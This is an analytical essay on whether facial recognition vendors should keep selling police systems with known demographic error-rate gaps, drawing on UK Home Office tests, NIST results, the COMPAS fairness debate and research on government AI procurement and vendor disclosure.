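Suppose a detective compares a picture with ten local suspects and would wrongly accept one stranger in 100. On average, he would make 0.1 false matches. Software that wrongly accepts one stranger in ten million, run against 19 million photographs, would make 1.9. The software is 100,000 times more accurate per comparison but still produces 19 times as many false matches. Human review will remove some of them, and a correct match can clear a suspect the detective wrongly picked. But if a woman lives 200 miles from the crime and no witness has named her, nobody would suspect her without the search. The police can also keep the software and reduce the gap by using a stricter threshold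 or buying a better algorithm.

The argument that a less careful seller would step in is partly a prediction about the market. Microsoft wrote in July 2018 that even if one or several companies changed their practices, problems would remain if others did not, because competition would let governments keep buying. Such substitution does happen: when Google left a Pentagon AI project that year, the data company Palantir filled the gap, according to Fortune (2023). But for the prediction to justify a sale, the replacement has to be worse. Let *h* be the harm the present system does, *r* the harm a replacement would do, and *q* the chance that the buyer finds one. Leaving aside the benefits of each system, continuing to sell does less harm than withdrawal only if

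*q* × *r* > *h*.

Suppose a vendor stops selling to a buyer that has an 80% chance of finding another supplier, and that there is no harm if the buyer finds none. Continuing to sell would then lead to less expected harm only if the new supplier's system would do over 25% more harm than the current one.

In the British case, the likely replacement was Idemia's algorithm, which did better than Cognitec's in the Laboratory's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that accuracy gaps between vendors are narrowing, so a buyer choosing among the leading products is less likely to end up with a much worse replacement. But a buyer that wants fewer questions might still choose a vendor that avoids public tests, and products with similar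 overall accuracy can differ in their error-rate gaps between demographic groups.

The argument that somebody else would supply the system also raises a moral difficulty, because it could excuse almost any sale, even one to police who the vendor knew would use the system to persecute a minority. A defender can avoid this by limiting the argument to vendors that sell on stricter terms than their rivals would. Such a vendor would have to say which errors its terms prevent, and it could not do so if it offered the buyer the same freedom as everyone else. Strict terms may send the buyer to a laxer rival, so the limited argument works best for a vendor whose product the buyer strongly prefers.

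Some defenders add that systems improve through use. The argument has some merit, since laboratory photographs are clearer than CCTV stills. According to POGO, even the AI researchers who urged Amazon to stop selling to police wanted tests of how such systems work in the real world. But a vendor can learn a good deal by running its software on closed cases, where investigators already know the right answer and nobody will be arrested because of the result.

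Live use improves a system only if someone records the errors and passes them on. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) quotes police describing a "tangible increase in community safety" from a three-month trial of live face recognition cameras supplied by the Japanese company NEC. To fix a gap in error rates, a vendor needs to know how often officers stopped the wrong person and who those people were, which a scan count and a claim about safety don't show. A House of Lords committee wanted the Home Office to require feedback from operators of live face recognition in Britain and to report on it publicly, to ensure that officers really did make the final decision. The *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee’s letter* says the UK government "does not see the need to ensure that this happens in practice".

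The argument with the most public appeal is that crimes will go unsolved if vendors stop selling. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, but without a comparison with similar places, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports that the Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests from facial recognition in a year.

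These are real benefits, but the Croydon arrests are weak support for selling a biased system, because live cameras in Britain use NEC's algorithm, and the government says independent tests found no statistically significant bias by sex or ethnicity at the settings police use. Searches of the Police National Database have solved serious crimes too. In one case the government described to the Lords committee, police used a search to arrest, within 48 hours, a man who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. He later received a life sentence. The vendor's decision turns on how many such cases would go unsolved at a stricter threshold or with a better algorithm, which is certainly fewer than the total the technology has solved.

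A vendor that defends continued sales on the grounds that it is working on a repair should say when it will deliver the repair and what it will do if it misses that date, because the wait can last for years. The Home Office found the gap in its own tests in 2022 and expects forces to be able to adopt the new algorithm from 2027.

### Leaving the decision to elected governments

Microsoft made its case for legislation in July 2018, after critics had urged it to cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. The company said the contract covered email, calendars and document management, not face recognition. It argued that balancing public safety against freedom is a job for elected representatives, who should set the rules for companies, and that unelected companies should not set rules for the state. It also argued that a law binds every vendor at once and outlasts both a single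 administration and the controversy of the moment. Microsoft asked Congress to set up an expert commission and raised the possibility of a legal minimum for accuracy. That December it warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" and called for minimum legal requirements across the whole market, in a passage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Govt. regulation & company safeguards needed to prevent discrimination & surveillance*.

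None of this implies that a vendor may sell whatever is lawful. Microsoft itself rejected that conclusion, writing that the need for government leadership did not absolve technology companies of their own responsibilities and that it had turned down some customers because of the risk to human rights. A vendor can want a law and still refuse a sale until the law exists. The government also remains free to buy elsewhere, build its own system or legislate, so a refusal does not seem to take anything away from voters.

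The democratic objection has more force against a vendor that sells a system and then controls how the police use it. If a company could change the threshold for every force in the country, it would be making policing decisions without being accountable to voters, and it might change them under pressure from protesters or a large customer. The British government has been unwilling to give outsiders much control over live face recognition. When the Lords committee asked whether an independent party should approve the lists of people the cameras look for, the government replied that the police were "clearly the best placed" to decide. It would presumably object even more strongly to conditions set by a foreign software company.

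However, the argument assumes that an elected body has made a decision. In the same reply, the government said that a "comprehensive legal framework" already governed live face recognition, made up of common law powers, data protection, human rights and equality law, and published police policies. By November 2026 the Home Office was calling the existing rules a "vast patchwork". Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* had earlier pointed out that no law specified which threshold or technology forces should use. Police chiefs, not Parliament, chose the looser threshold for the Police National Database, so a vendor that deferred to "the government" on that point would in practice have deferred to its own customers.

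The case for deferring to the buyer is weaker still when the buyer does not tell elected representatives what it knows. In October 2023, a year after Home Office tests had found uneven performance, the policing minister wrote to every chief constable and police and crime commissioner encouraging them to double their searches of the database. The government told the Lords committee about that letter, and said that an update had improved the algorithm and that the National Physical Laboratory was testing it. It did not mention the Home Office's 2022 findings in that passage. When the Laboratory's report appeared, the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, spoke of "a concerning in-built bias".

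A supporter of deference can answer that democratic institutions correct such failures without help from vendors. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not done enough to check its live system for bias, and independent testing followed. This counts in favour of the courts, but the ruling came only after somebody sued, and people can rarely sue if they don't know that a search returned their picture.

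Legislation would make this argument much stronger. The Home Office plans to require independent tests for bias and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force. If Parliament debated the test results and accepted a small remaining gap, a vendor would have far better reason to sell on those terms than Cognitec had. But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), which welcomed the plans in mid-November, noted that the bill was not yet before Parliament. The commissioner, William Webster, also asked who would judge whether each use was effective and acceptable, and how technical standards would emerge. Until these questions are answered, a vendor that wants elected bodies to decide should at least make sure that they and the regulator have its test results.

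### Conditions for responsible sale

Vendors' promises about disclosure, settings and training would protect people better if they were written into contracts. Four conditions would cover most of the failures described above.

| Condition | What the contract would require | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test results by group | The vendor supplies independent results for each version, by sex, age and ethnicity, at every threshold the buyer may use, and the buyer publishes them | The test uses clearer pictures or a smaller database than the police do |
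| Minimum threshold | The software rejects searches below an agreed threshold, which the parties recalculate as the database grows | The police lose some true matches |
| Duty to notify | Each party tells the other and the regulator within, say, 30 days when it measures a gap or learns of a wrongful stop or arrest | A party avoids testing, so it has nothing to report |
| Right to suspend | The vendor may stop the service, after notice, if the buyer evades the threshold or refuses a repair | The vendor keeps quiet to protect its income |

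Support for independent testing is broad. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, notes in *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* that algorithms funded by the Home Office must already undergo it. Microsoft wanted the law to ensure that third parties could test for bias. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, welcomed that proposal but criticised the company for limiting human review to "consequential cases". In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO goes further and calls for every force to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from the choice of people on a watchlist, which a vendor cannot test for alone because the police compile the list.

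The minimum threshold should be based on a maximum error rate. Because the live police database is much larger than the Laboratory's, the chance of an error in each comparison would have to be about 105 times lower to keep the same false positive rate. A threshold copied from the Laboratory's results would probably be too low. The contract could instead set a maximum number of false matches per 1,000 searches for the worst-served group, and the parties would then find the threshold that meets this limit on the buyer's own data.

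A duty to notify would have changed the British case more than any other term, because Cognitec and the ICO would have learned of the Home Office's results in 2022. When the story broke, Webster told Wilding and Boffey that the Home Office should consider how to inform regulators promptly of known risks of bias. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft pushes urgency of regulating facial recognition technology* reports that Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2018 that the company had seen no abuses of its face recognition. Notification would make such assurances somewhat more credible, since a vendor is unlikely to see abuses that its customers have no duty to report.

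The right to suspend is the hardest condition to justify, because it gives a private company power over police work. A vendor could threaten to use it in a dispute about price, and a sudden stop could interrupt the search for a kidnapped child. But without some sanction, a buyer could freely break the other terms. A workable clause would let the vendor suspend only after a regulator or independent laboratory had confirmed the breach, and would exempt searches where a life is at risk. It should also require the vendor to suspend once the breach is confirmed, since the vendor would lose its fee and so will be tempted to wait. If a police force refuses to sign such terms, the vendor has little reason to expect the force to follow them as advice.

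## Whether an error-rate gap is a fault in the product or in its use

Vendors and their critics often agree that an error-rate gap exists but disagree about its cause. If the algorithm causes it, the vendor has sold a faulty product. If the buyer's cameras, database or threshold cause it, the same software might work well elsewhere, and stopping sales would penalise careful buyers too. The most useful evidence comes from NIST, which runs many vendors' algorithms on the same photographs, so differences between their results must come from the algorithms.

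### What the US government tests measure

NIST published its best-known results in December 2019, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The report covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million photographs from American government databases. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates often differed by less than a factor of three. In one-to-one comparison, false positives were more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. In searches of 1.6 million FBI custody photographs, they were more common for Black women. But the algorithms varied widely, and NIST noted that those with the smallest gaps in one-to-many search were also among the most accurate.

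The two kinds of error tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on image quality, and a camera that underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for very tall people can produce a gap by itself. A buyer can correct that with better lighting and cameras. But false matches occur even with excellent portraits. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, attributes the gap in false matches to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse faces or did not train them to equalise false positive rates.

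In results from 2019, some algorithms developed in Asia showed no large difference in false matches between Asian and white faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more Asian faces. A gap in false matches on good photographs is therefore strong evidence of a weakness in the product.

A vendor may still be unable to remove the gap completely. The Federation of American Scientists describes a training set with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces in it consistently appeared larger. There is also no agreed list of racial categories to balance. The Federation concludes that completely unbiased training data is beyond current technology, so the fair comparison for a vendor is with its best competitors.

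NIST makes that comparison possible with a single ratio for each algorithm in one-to-one tests. It sorts people into 50 groups by region of birth (five), age (five) and sex (two). It then compares portraits of different people from the same group, because strangers of the same sex, age and origin are the hardest to tell apart. The threshold is the same for every group and gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003. Then

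ratio = false match rate of the worst-served group ÷ false match rate of the best-served group.

The ratio of the worst rate to the best uses only the two most extreme groups and ignores the other 48. Estimates for small groups are noisy, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. NIST therefore also publishes other measures, including the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates. If three groups have 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons, the worst rate is 100 times the best, 10 times the geometric mean and only 2.7 times the ordinary average. A vendor can choose the most flattering measure. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that in 2022 Corsight, an Israeli vendor, announced equal false match rates for Black and white people in a test where its worst group's rate was 20.63 times the geometric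 mean. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research showing that no single measure can reliably assess bias in these systems.

### How far the best vendors have closed the gap

High overall accuracy does not guarantee a small gap. The Federation of American Scientists found that the most accurate one-to-one algorithm in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. About one in 50 comparisons for these women was a false match. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading vendor, told the Federation that his company finds racial differences of only about 1.5 times in practice. This figure may be accurate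 for the company's customers' data, but outsiders cannot check it.

NIST's one-to-many test is more relevant to police searches. Its examples include a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and another about 19 times higher for West African women. For one algorithm in the same table, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

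Part of these differences comes from the test database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group offers more chances for a false match. Since most false matches happen within a group, dividing each group's false positive rate by its numbers in the database gives a rough rate per comparison. The gap of 200 then shrinks to about 60, while the gap of 19 grows to about 50. So the make-up of a buyer's database can exaggerate a weakness in the algorithm or hide it. NIST's own examples of the adjusted figures put the rate for West African women at about 4 times the European women's rate with one algorithm and about 60 times with another. (The adjustment does not work for algorithms that search without comparing the probe with each photograph separately.)

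More recent evidence shows the same spread. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk to specialists in dependable computing, Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who led the 2019 study, described an algorithm that returned a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for Eastern European men (Grother, 2026). In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest one-to-many test and said it was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST* covers a similar announcement from 2022. But gaps remained across the market in September 2026, according to Singal's (2026) report on new one-to-one results, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

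The figures support the claim that a large gap is avoidable, at least with clear photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's independent test of Idemia's algorithm, which is stronger evidence than the company's own announcements, found no gap at suitable settings, and some of NIST's examples come close. The figures do not show that every vendor could quickly do as well. The Federation found that some leading developers had greatly reduced their gaps between versions since 2018, while others had made no progress or got worse.

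The industry replies that error rates can be tiny even when one is many times the other. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate was 10 times higher for Black women than for white men, but still only 0.1%. That rate would be reassuring for unlocking a phone, but the errors add up when police search thousands of photographs. A stricter threshold would reduce them, so how serious the gap is depends partly on who chooses the threshold.

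The answer also depends on how the gap changes with poor photographs, and experts disagree about that. The Federation thinks a high ratio under ideal conditions may predict an equal or higher one on surveillance footage, where errors are also far more common. NIST says poor pictures may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm. Until somebody tests this properly, a vendor should not assume that a small gap on portraits will stay small on CCTV.

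### Who controls the threshold

The dispute about thresholds became serious in July 2018, when the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress and nearly two-fifths of the false matches, so the error rate was roughly 10% for them and 4% for white members.

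According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon replied that a confidence threshold of 80% suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, but that police should use 99%. It also said that the arrest photographs might have contained a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would produce more false matches for members of the same groups. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, reported in *Thoughts on Machine Learning Accuracy* (2018) that the company had repeated the search against more than 850,000 faces at the 99% threshold and found no false matches.

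Amazon is right about the database. The choice of arrest photographs could explain the entire two-and-a-half-fold difference, so the ACLU's test is weak evidence that the algorithm itself was biased. The test is better evidence of what would happen in practice, because real police databases are often skewed in the same way. Wood's result shows that a strict setting can prevent false matches, but how useful that setting is to police depends on how many true matches the system still finds at 99%, especially when the picture is blurred.

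There is little sign that American police followed the advice. The Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it set no threshold, which was normal practice. According to NIST, law enforcement agencies have historically set their systems to return a fixed number of candidates. Grother illustrates a newer approach with Clearview AI, a vendor popular with American police. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the user can then lower the threshold to 42 and receive two leads. British police chiefs did much the same nationally when they returned to a looser threshold in 2024.

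When the software searches without a threshold, it always returns somebody, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group and the gap disappears. Catching false matches then depends on the officer who looks at the candidates. A vendor could truthfully report equal error rates for such a system, but a buyer could not tell from them whether the system was safe.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for letting users set the threshold. The right threshold depends on the size of the database, the quality of the photographs and the urgency of the case, and the police know more about all of these than vendors do. A detective with one dark picture of a kidnapper may sensibly accept a long list of weak candidates.

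But users have limited freedom in choosing a threshold. NIST says that buyers often use the one their supplier recommends, which the developer may have worked out on people unlike those in the buyer's database. A score of 80% also doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. And a system normally applies one threshold to everyone, because it cannot adjust to the person in the probe image. The police can therefore protect the worst-served group only by losing some true matches in every group, and the vendor's algorithm determines how many they lose.

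A vendor that can set a minimum threshold in its software should therefore do so when it knows that lower settings expose one group to many more false matches. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, and the vendor can base the minimum on that. Local knowledge is a good reason to let police raise the threshold freely, but a weaker reason to let them lower it without limit, because the people who bear the extra errors have no say. A senior officer could approve exceptions in urgent cases, and each exception would be recorded.

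### Why risk scores are different

A risk score can have different error rates for different groups even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. The best-known example is COMPAS, which was sold by a company then called Northpointe and which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that the score was about equally precise for both groups. Among defendants rated as medium or high risk, 63% of Black people and 59% of white people did reoffend.

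Both sides were right about the numbers. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags go on to reoffend (its precision), and the score flags 60% of those who reoffend (its detection rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score flags (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone the score flags | 500 | 200 |
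| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The score works equally well in both groups by two sensible measures, yet people in group A who stay out of trouble are four times as likely to get a bad score. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, gave the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *b* is the share of a group that reoffends,

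false positive rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection rate.

When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 10% at the same precision would mean detecting only 15% of its reoffenders instead of 60%. Keeping the detection rate at 60% would require raising precision to about 86%, which may be impossible with the information available.

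The difference in reoffending rates explains only part of the gap in Broward County. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If precision and detection were equal for both groups, the rule would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times higher for Black defendants, but the measured rate was about 1.9 times higher. Most of the remainder arose because the score flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. The reoffending rates are also questionable because they count only people the police caught. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, policing partly causes the difference between the groups, and a vendor that trains a score on those arrests has chosen to build that difference into its product.

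A higher reoffending rate can help explain why a group has more false positives in risk scoring, but face matching has no comparable explanation. A defendant who does not reoffend may still have had a 60% chance of doing so, and a group with more reoffenders will probably contain more such people. A woman who is not in the police database has no chance of being the right match, whatever her group, and the false positive identification rate counts only searches for people who are not in the database. If the police searched for more Black women who were in the database, they would get more correct matches, but the false positive rate for Black women would stay the same.

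The conflict between measures also disappears when a system makes almost no mistakes, because precision and detection then approach 100% in every group. Nobody can predict crime that well, but Idemia's algorithm matched faces that accurately in the Laboratory's test. A vendor of face recognition can still point to the make-up of the database, as Amazon did, but it cannot say it is mathematically unavoidable that its algorithm confuses Black women with one another more often than it confuses white men.

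### Whether people would do any better

People also misidentify faces of other races more often than faces of their own. Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined the results of 39 papers, with nearly 5,000 participants, in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (2001). They found that people were 1.56 times as likely to wrongly "recognise" a new face if it belonged to another race. Those memory tests resemble an eyewitness's task more than that of a detective comparing photographs. But Ahmed Megreya and colleagues found the same weakness in British and Egyptian volunteers who had the photographs in front of them (*The Other-Race Effect Does Not Rely on Memory*, 2011).

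These gaps are much smaller than the ratios of 10 or 100 in NIST's tests, but people make many more mistakes overall. Grother judges software far superior to people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the person comparing them is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins, and in ruling out a match because of a small feature such as a mole. People's ability also varies widely, and in a 2018 comparison he cites, four of the groups of people tested included someone with a perfect score.

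The more important comparison is with an officer who reviews the software's candidates, since that is how police use these systems. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested how well people do this, using candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

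Reviewing candidates is harder than ordinary face matching because the software has already picked the most similar strangers from a huge database. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related point: the software is often more accurate than the reviewer and tends to fail on difficult cases, so a human check may not catch its mistakes. The two gaps can also multiply. For any group,

rate of false matches after review = software's false positive rate × share of false candidates the reviewer accepts.

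Suppose the software wrongly lists a candidate 10 times as often in searches for Black women as in searches for white women, and white reviewers accept a wrong candidate 1.5 times as often when she is Black. After review, the error rate is 15 times as high for Black women. Review would still reduce the total number of errors, perhaps greatly, but it would make the inequality worse. A vendor should therefore not treat human review as a cure for a gap in its algorithm unless someone has measured the error rates of the algorithm and reviewers working together.

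### When a known gap is a product fault

It is reasonable to call a known gap a fault in the product if it persists when a competent buyer uses the system as the vendor supplies it, with suitable photographs, and if the vendor could have avoided most of it without losing many true matches. "As the vendor supplies it" includes the default threshold and any lower settings the software accepts without warning. The best evidence that the vendor could have avoided the gap is a competitor's product, or the vendor's own later version, that does much better on the same test.

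On this test, Rekognition's 80% default would have been a fault for police use if the software had produced a large gap at that setting, even if it worked perfectly at 99%. Amazon knew the stricter setting was safer and could have made it the default for police. A system that misses dark-skinned suspects because a police force has badly lit cameras is not faulty, unless the vendor also supplied the cameras or promised that the system would work with them. The part of the COMPAS gap caused by different reoffending rates is not a product fault either, since no repair would remove it. That part of the gap may still be a good reason for a court not to jail people based on a score.

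Cognitec's version 5.5 fails the test by 2025, because a slightly higher minimum would have removed most of its gap with little downside and Idemia's algorithm avoided the gap entirely. It is harder to say whether version 5.5 was already faulty when Cognitec released it in 2020, because that depends on what rival products could do then. A police force may buy software that is as good as anything on the market and find a few years later that its gap has become a fault, even though the software hasn't changed. Grother warns buyers about the risk of keeping old algorithms and recommends contracts that let them upgrade regularly.

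## What government purchasing rewards

A police force that wants the right to upgrade its face search software, as Grother recommends, has to negotiate that right before it signs the contract, because afterwards it has little to bargain with. The same is true of access to test results for each demographic group. Whether a gap between groups becomes known therefore depends partly on purchasing rules, often the same ones governments use to buy pencils and school buses. It also depends on whether a vendor that admits to a gap risks losing the sale.

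### How a public purchase runs

A large purchase starts when the department that will use the system describes the task, estimates the cost and finds the money. Officials could ask at this stage whom the system's mistakes would harm. But if they define the task as "more matches from CCTV", a system that returns more false matches may look like an improvement.

The buyer then publishes a tender, which lists its requirements and invites vendors to bid. If the tender requires independently measured error rates by sex, age and ethnicity, the bids should reveal any gap between groups, or the buyer will at least see which bidders refuse to answer. If it requires only overall accuracy, a vendor can answer truthfully without mentioning the gap.

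Next, officials score the bids. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, describe a US city where ten evaluators gave each bid up to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. A known gap affects the result only if some criterion covers it, and even then a low price can outweigh it. In this invented example, the buyer gives five points out of 100 for equal performance across groups:

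| | Price (40) | Overall accuracy (40) | Support (15) | Equal performance (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A: £4m, large gap | 40 | 38 | 13 | 0 | 91 |
| Vendor B: £5m, no gap | 32 | 38 | 13 | 5 | 88 |

Vendor A wins despite scoring zero points for equal performance between groups. If the tender had set a maximum performance gap as a pass-or-fail requirement, A would have been eliminated before anyone compared prices.

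The buyer and the winning vendor then sign a contract that sets the price, the duration and who pays if somebody sues. One purchasing specialist told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating whether a vendor would cover the city in a lawsuit over bias. The cities had to sign before they could use software that vendors kept behind a paywall, and several officials regretted the terms once harms appeared.

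When the contract nears its end, the buyer can renew it or hold a new tender. Renewal is a good time to demand new test results, but buyers can easily treat it as paperwork. A force that renews without testing may keep using a system with a gap that a rival's product, or the vendor's own newer version, has already closed.

### What happened when cities asked questions

Many purchases skip most of these steps. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in technology or innovation departments. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. The cities used AI in many ways, including in chatbots, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors.

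City staff could often buy software with a government payment card, without telling anyone, if the price was below a limit that varied by city. An IT director in one city said his department had little oversight, or even knowledge, of purchases below a five-figure sum. The same city let the police and schools buy technology without consulting the IT department. Free software can escape review too. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing system as a "philanthropic gift". Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, and they often accept that government's terms.

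Software that directs the police can be risky even when it is inexpensive, so a cost threshold is a poor way to decide which of these purchases to review. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the police paid $20,500 for their first year of crime prediction software, according to The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023). A city with a threshold above that price could have bought the software without any review.

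Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI through such routes. Their interviews show convincingly how the routes work, but they covered only 19 people in seven cities, chosen through personal contacts, so they cannot establish what share of purchases is made this way. Governments probably use these routes more often for cheap office tools than for a national face search system.

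Vendors did not always answer buyers' questions. They often claimed that the information was their intellectual property, and three interviewees said vendors had refused to provide accuracy figures broken down by demographic or other group. All three worked for cities of more than 500,000 people, which should have more bargaining power than most. A gunshot detection vendor gave one city neither an evaluation of its system nor advice on how to do one, so the staff devised their own measures.

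When vendors did answer, officials could not always tell whether the answer was good. A privacy specialist said her department asked for performance figures but did not know what level of accuracy or error to accept. The independent tests described earlier would help, because they let a buyer compare competing vendors even if nobody has set a maximum acceptable error rate.

Some vendors were candid about their systems' weaknesses, and they did not always lose the customer. For example, a drone company told a city that its autonomous system worked poorly in certain places, and the city wrote rules to keep the drones out of them.

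The consequences of a bad answer depended largely on who could stop the purchase. In one city, where the council had made an AI review compulsory, the IT director refused to buy from a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Johnson and colleagues don't say how many. Still, the contrast suggests that a city gains more from giving its reviewers a veto than from adding questions to a form.

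### What vendors wrote on their fact sheets

Many American governments now ask vendors to complete the same form, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The coalition is a group of more than 600 public bodies, and its form has 23 open questions about how a system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (detailed information), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group.

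The vendors were best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that its system had learned from "tens of thousands of images". On ten more sheets, vendors identified the type of data but rarely said how they had obtained it or which populations it covered.

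Reporting on performance was worse still. Twenty-one sheets contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. No sheet earned the top score, which required a method as well as results. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Another admitted that its chatbot had reached 79.5% on a measure of correct and relevant answers, short of its 90% target, but didn't explain the test. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare them.

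The sheets rarely included tests that would have revealed a system's limits or potential harms, such as an error-rate gap. One vendor answered that it managed algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. A buyer would still have to find out what the reviewers do and whether they correct the gap or widen it, as can happen with face matches. Another vendor, asked about performance, cited a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time.

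The interviews help explain these answers. The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors use them as advertising. They also expect that anything they tell a government will reach competitors through public records laws. Many build on another company's model and don't know how the developer trained it. Not all officials pressed for detail, and one said they did not care how the programming worked as long as it solved the problem. The Coalition's review focuses on whether a sheet is complete rather than accurate.

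Vendors can reasonably keep their training methods secret from competitors, but competition is a poor reason to withhold error rates, because a false match rate for each group reveals very little about how an algorithm works. Dozens of face recognition developers let NIST publish these rates. A vendor that resells another firm's model may not know what data the model was trained on, but it can still test the finished product on different groups of people.

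Vendors in general are probably less open than the 39 sheets suggest, since these companies had chosen to work with the Coalition. Most of the products Kuehnert and colleagues describe are office tools and services for residents, whereas face recognition vendors are subject to more public testing. Vendors may also tell a buyer more in private than they disclose in the sheets. But Johnson and colleagues found that vendors refused private requests too, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

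### When silence pays

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that sellers have reason to disclose even bad news. Suppose four vendors' systems produce 1, 10, 50 and 100 false matches per 1,000 searches for the worst-served group. If no vendor discloses its figure, a sensible buyer assumes the average, about 40, for each. The best vendor therefore discloses. The buyer now assumes that the other three average about 53, so the second vendor discloses too, and then the third. The buyer can then infer that the one vendor still silent has the worst system.

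In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may hide any of them but cannot falsify them, perhaps because the buyer can watch a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. A buyer who orders *q* units at price *p* gets

payoff = θ*F*(*q*) − *pq*,

where θ is the product's quality and *F* rises more slowly as the order grows. The buyer does best by ordering until θ*F*′(*q*) = *p*, so the lower he thinks the quality is, the less he buys and the smaller the salesman's commission. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, he assumes the worst about it. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

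The conditions that would lead vendors to disclose bias voluntarily are mostly absent when a government buys AI. Disclosure can help competitors or lose the vendor the sale. Buyers often cannot verify claims based on a vendor's internal tests. They also cannot tell a vendor that is hiding bias from one that never looked for it, which gives vendors a reason not to look.

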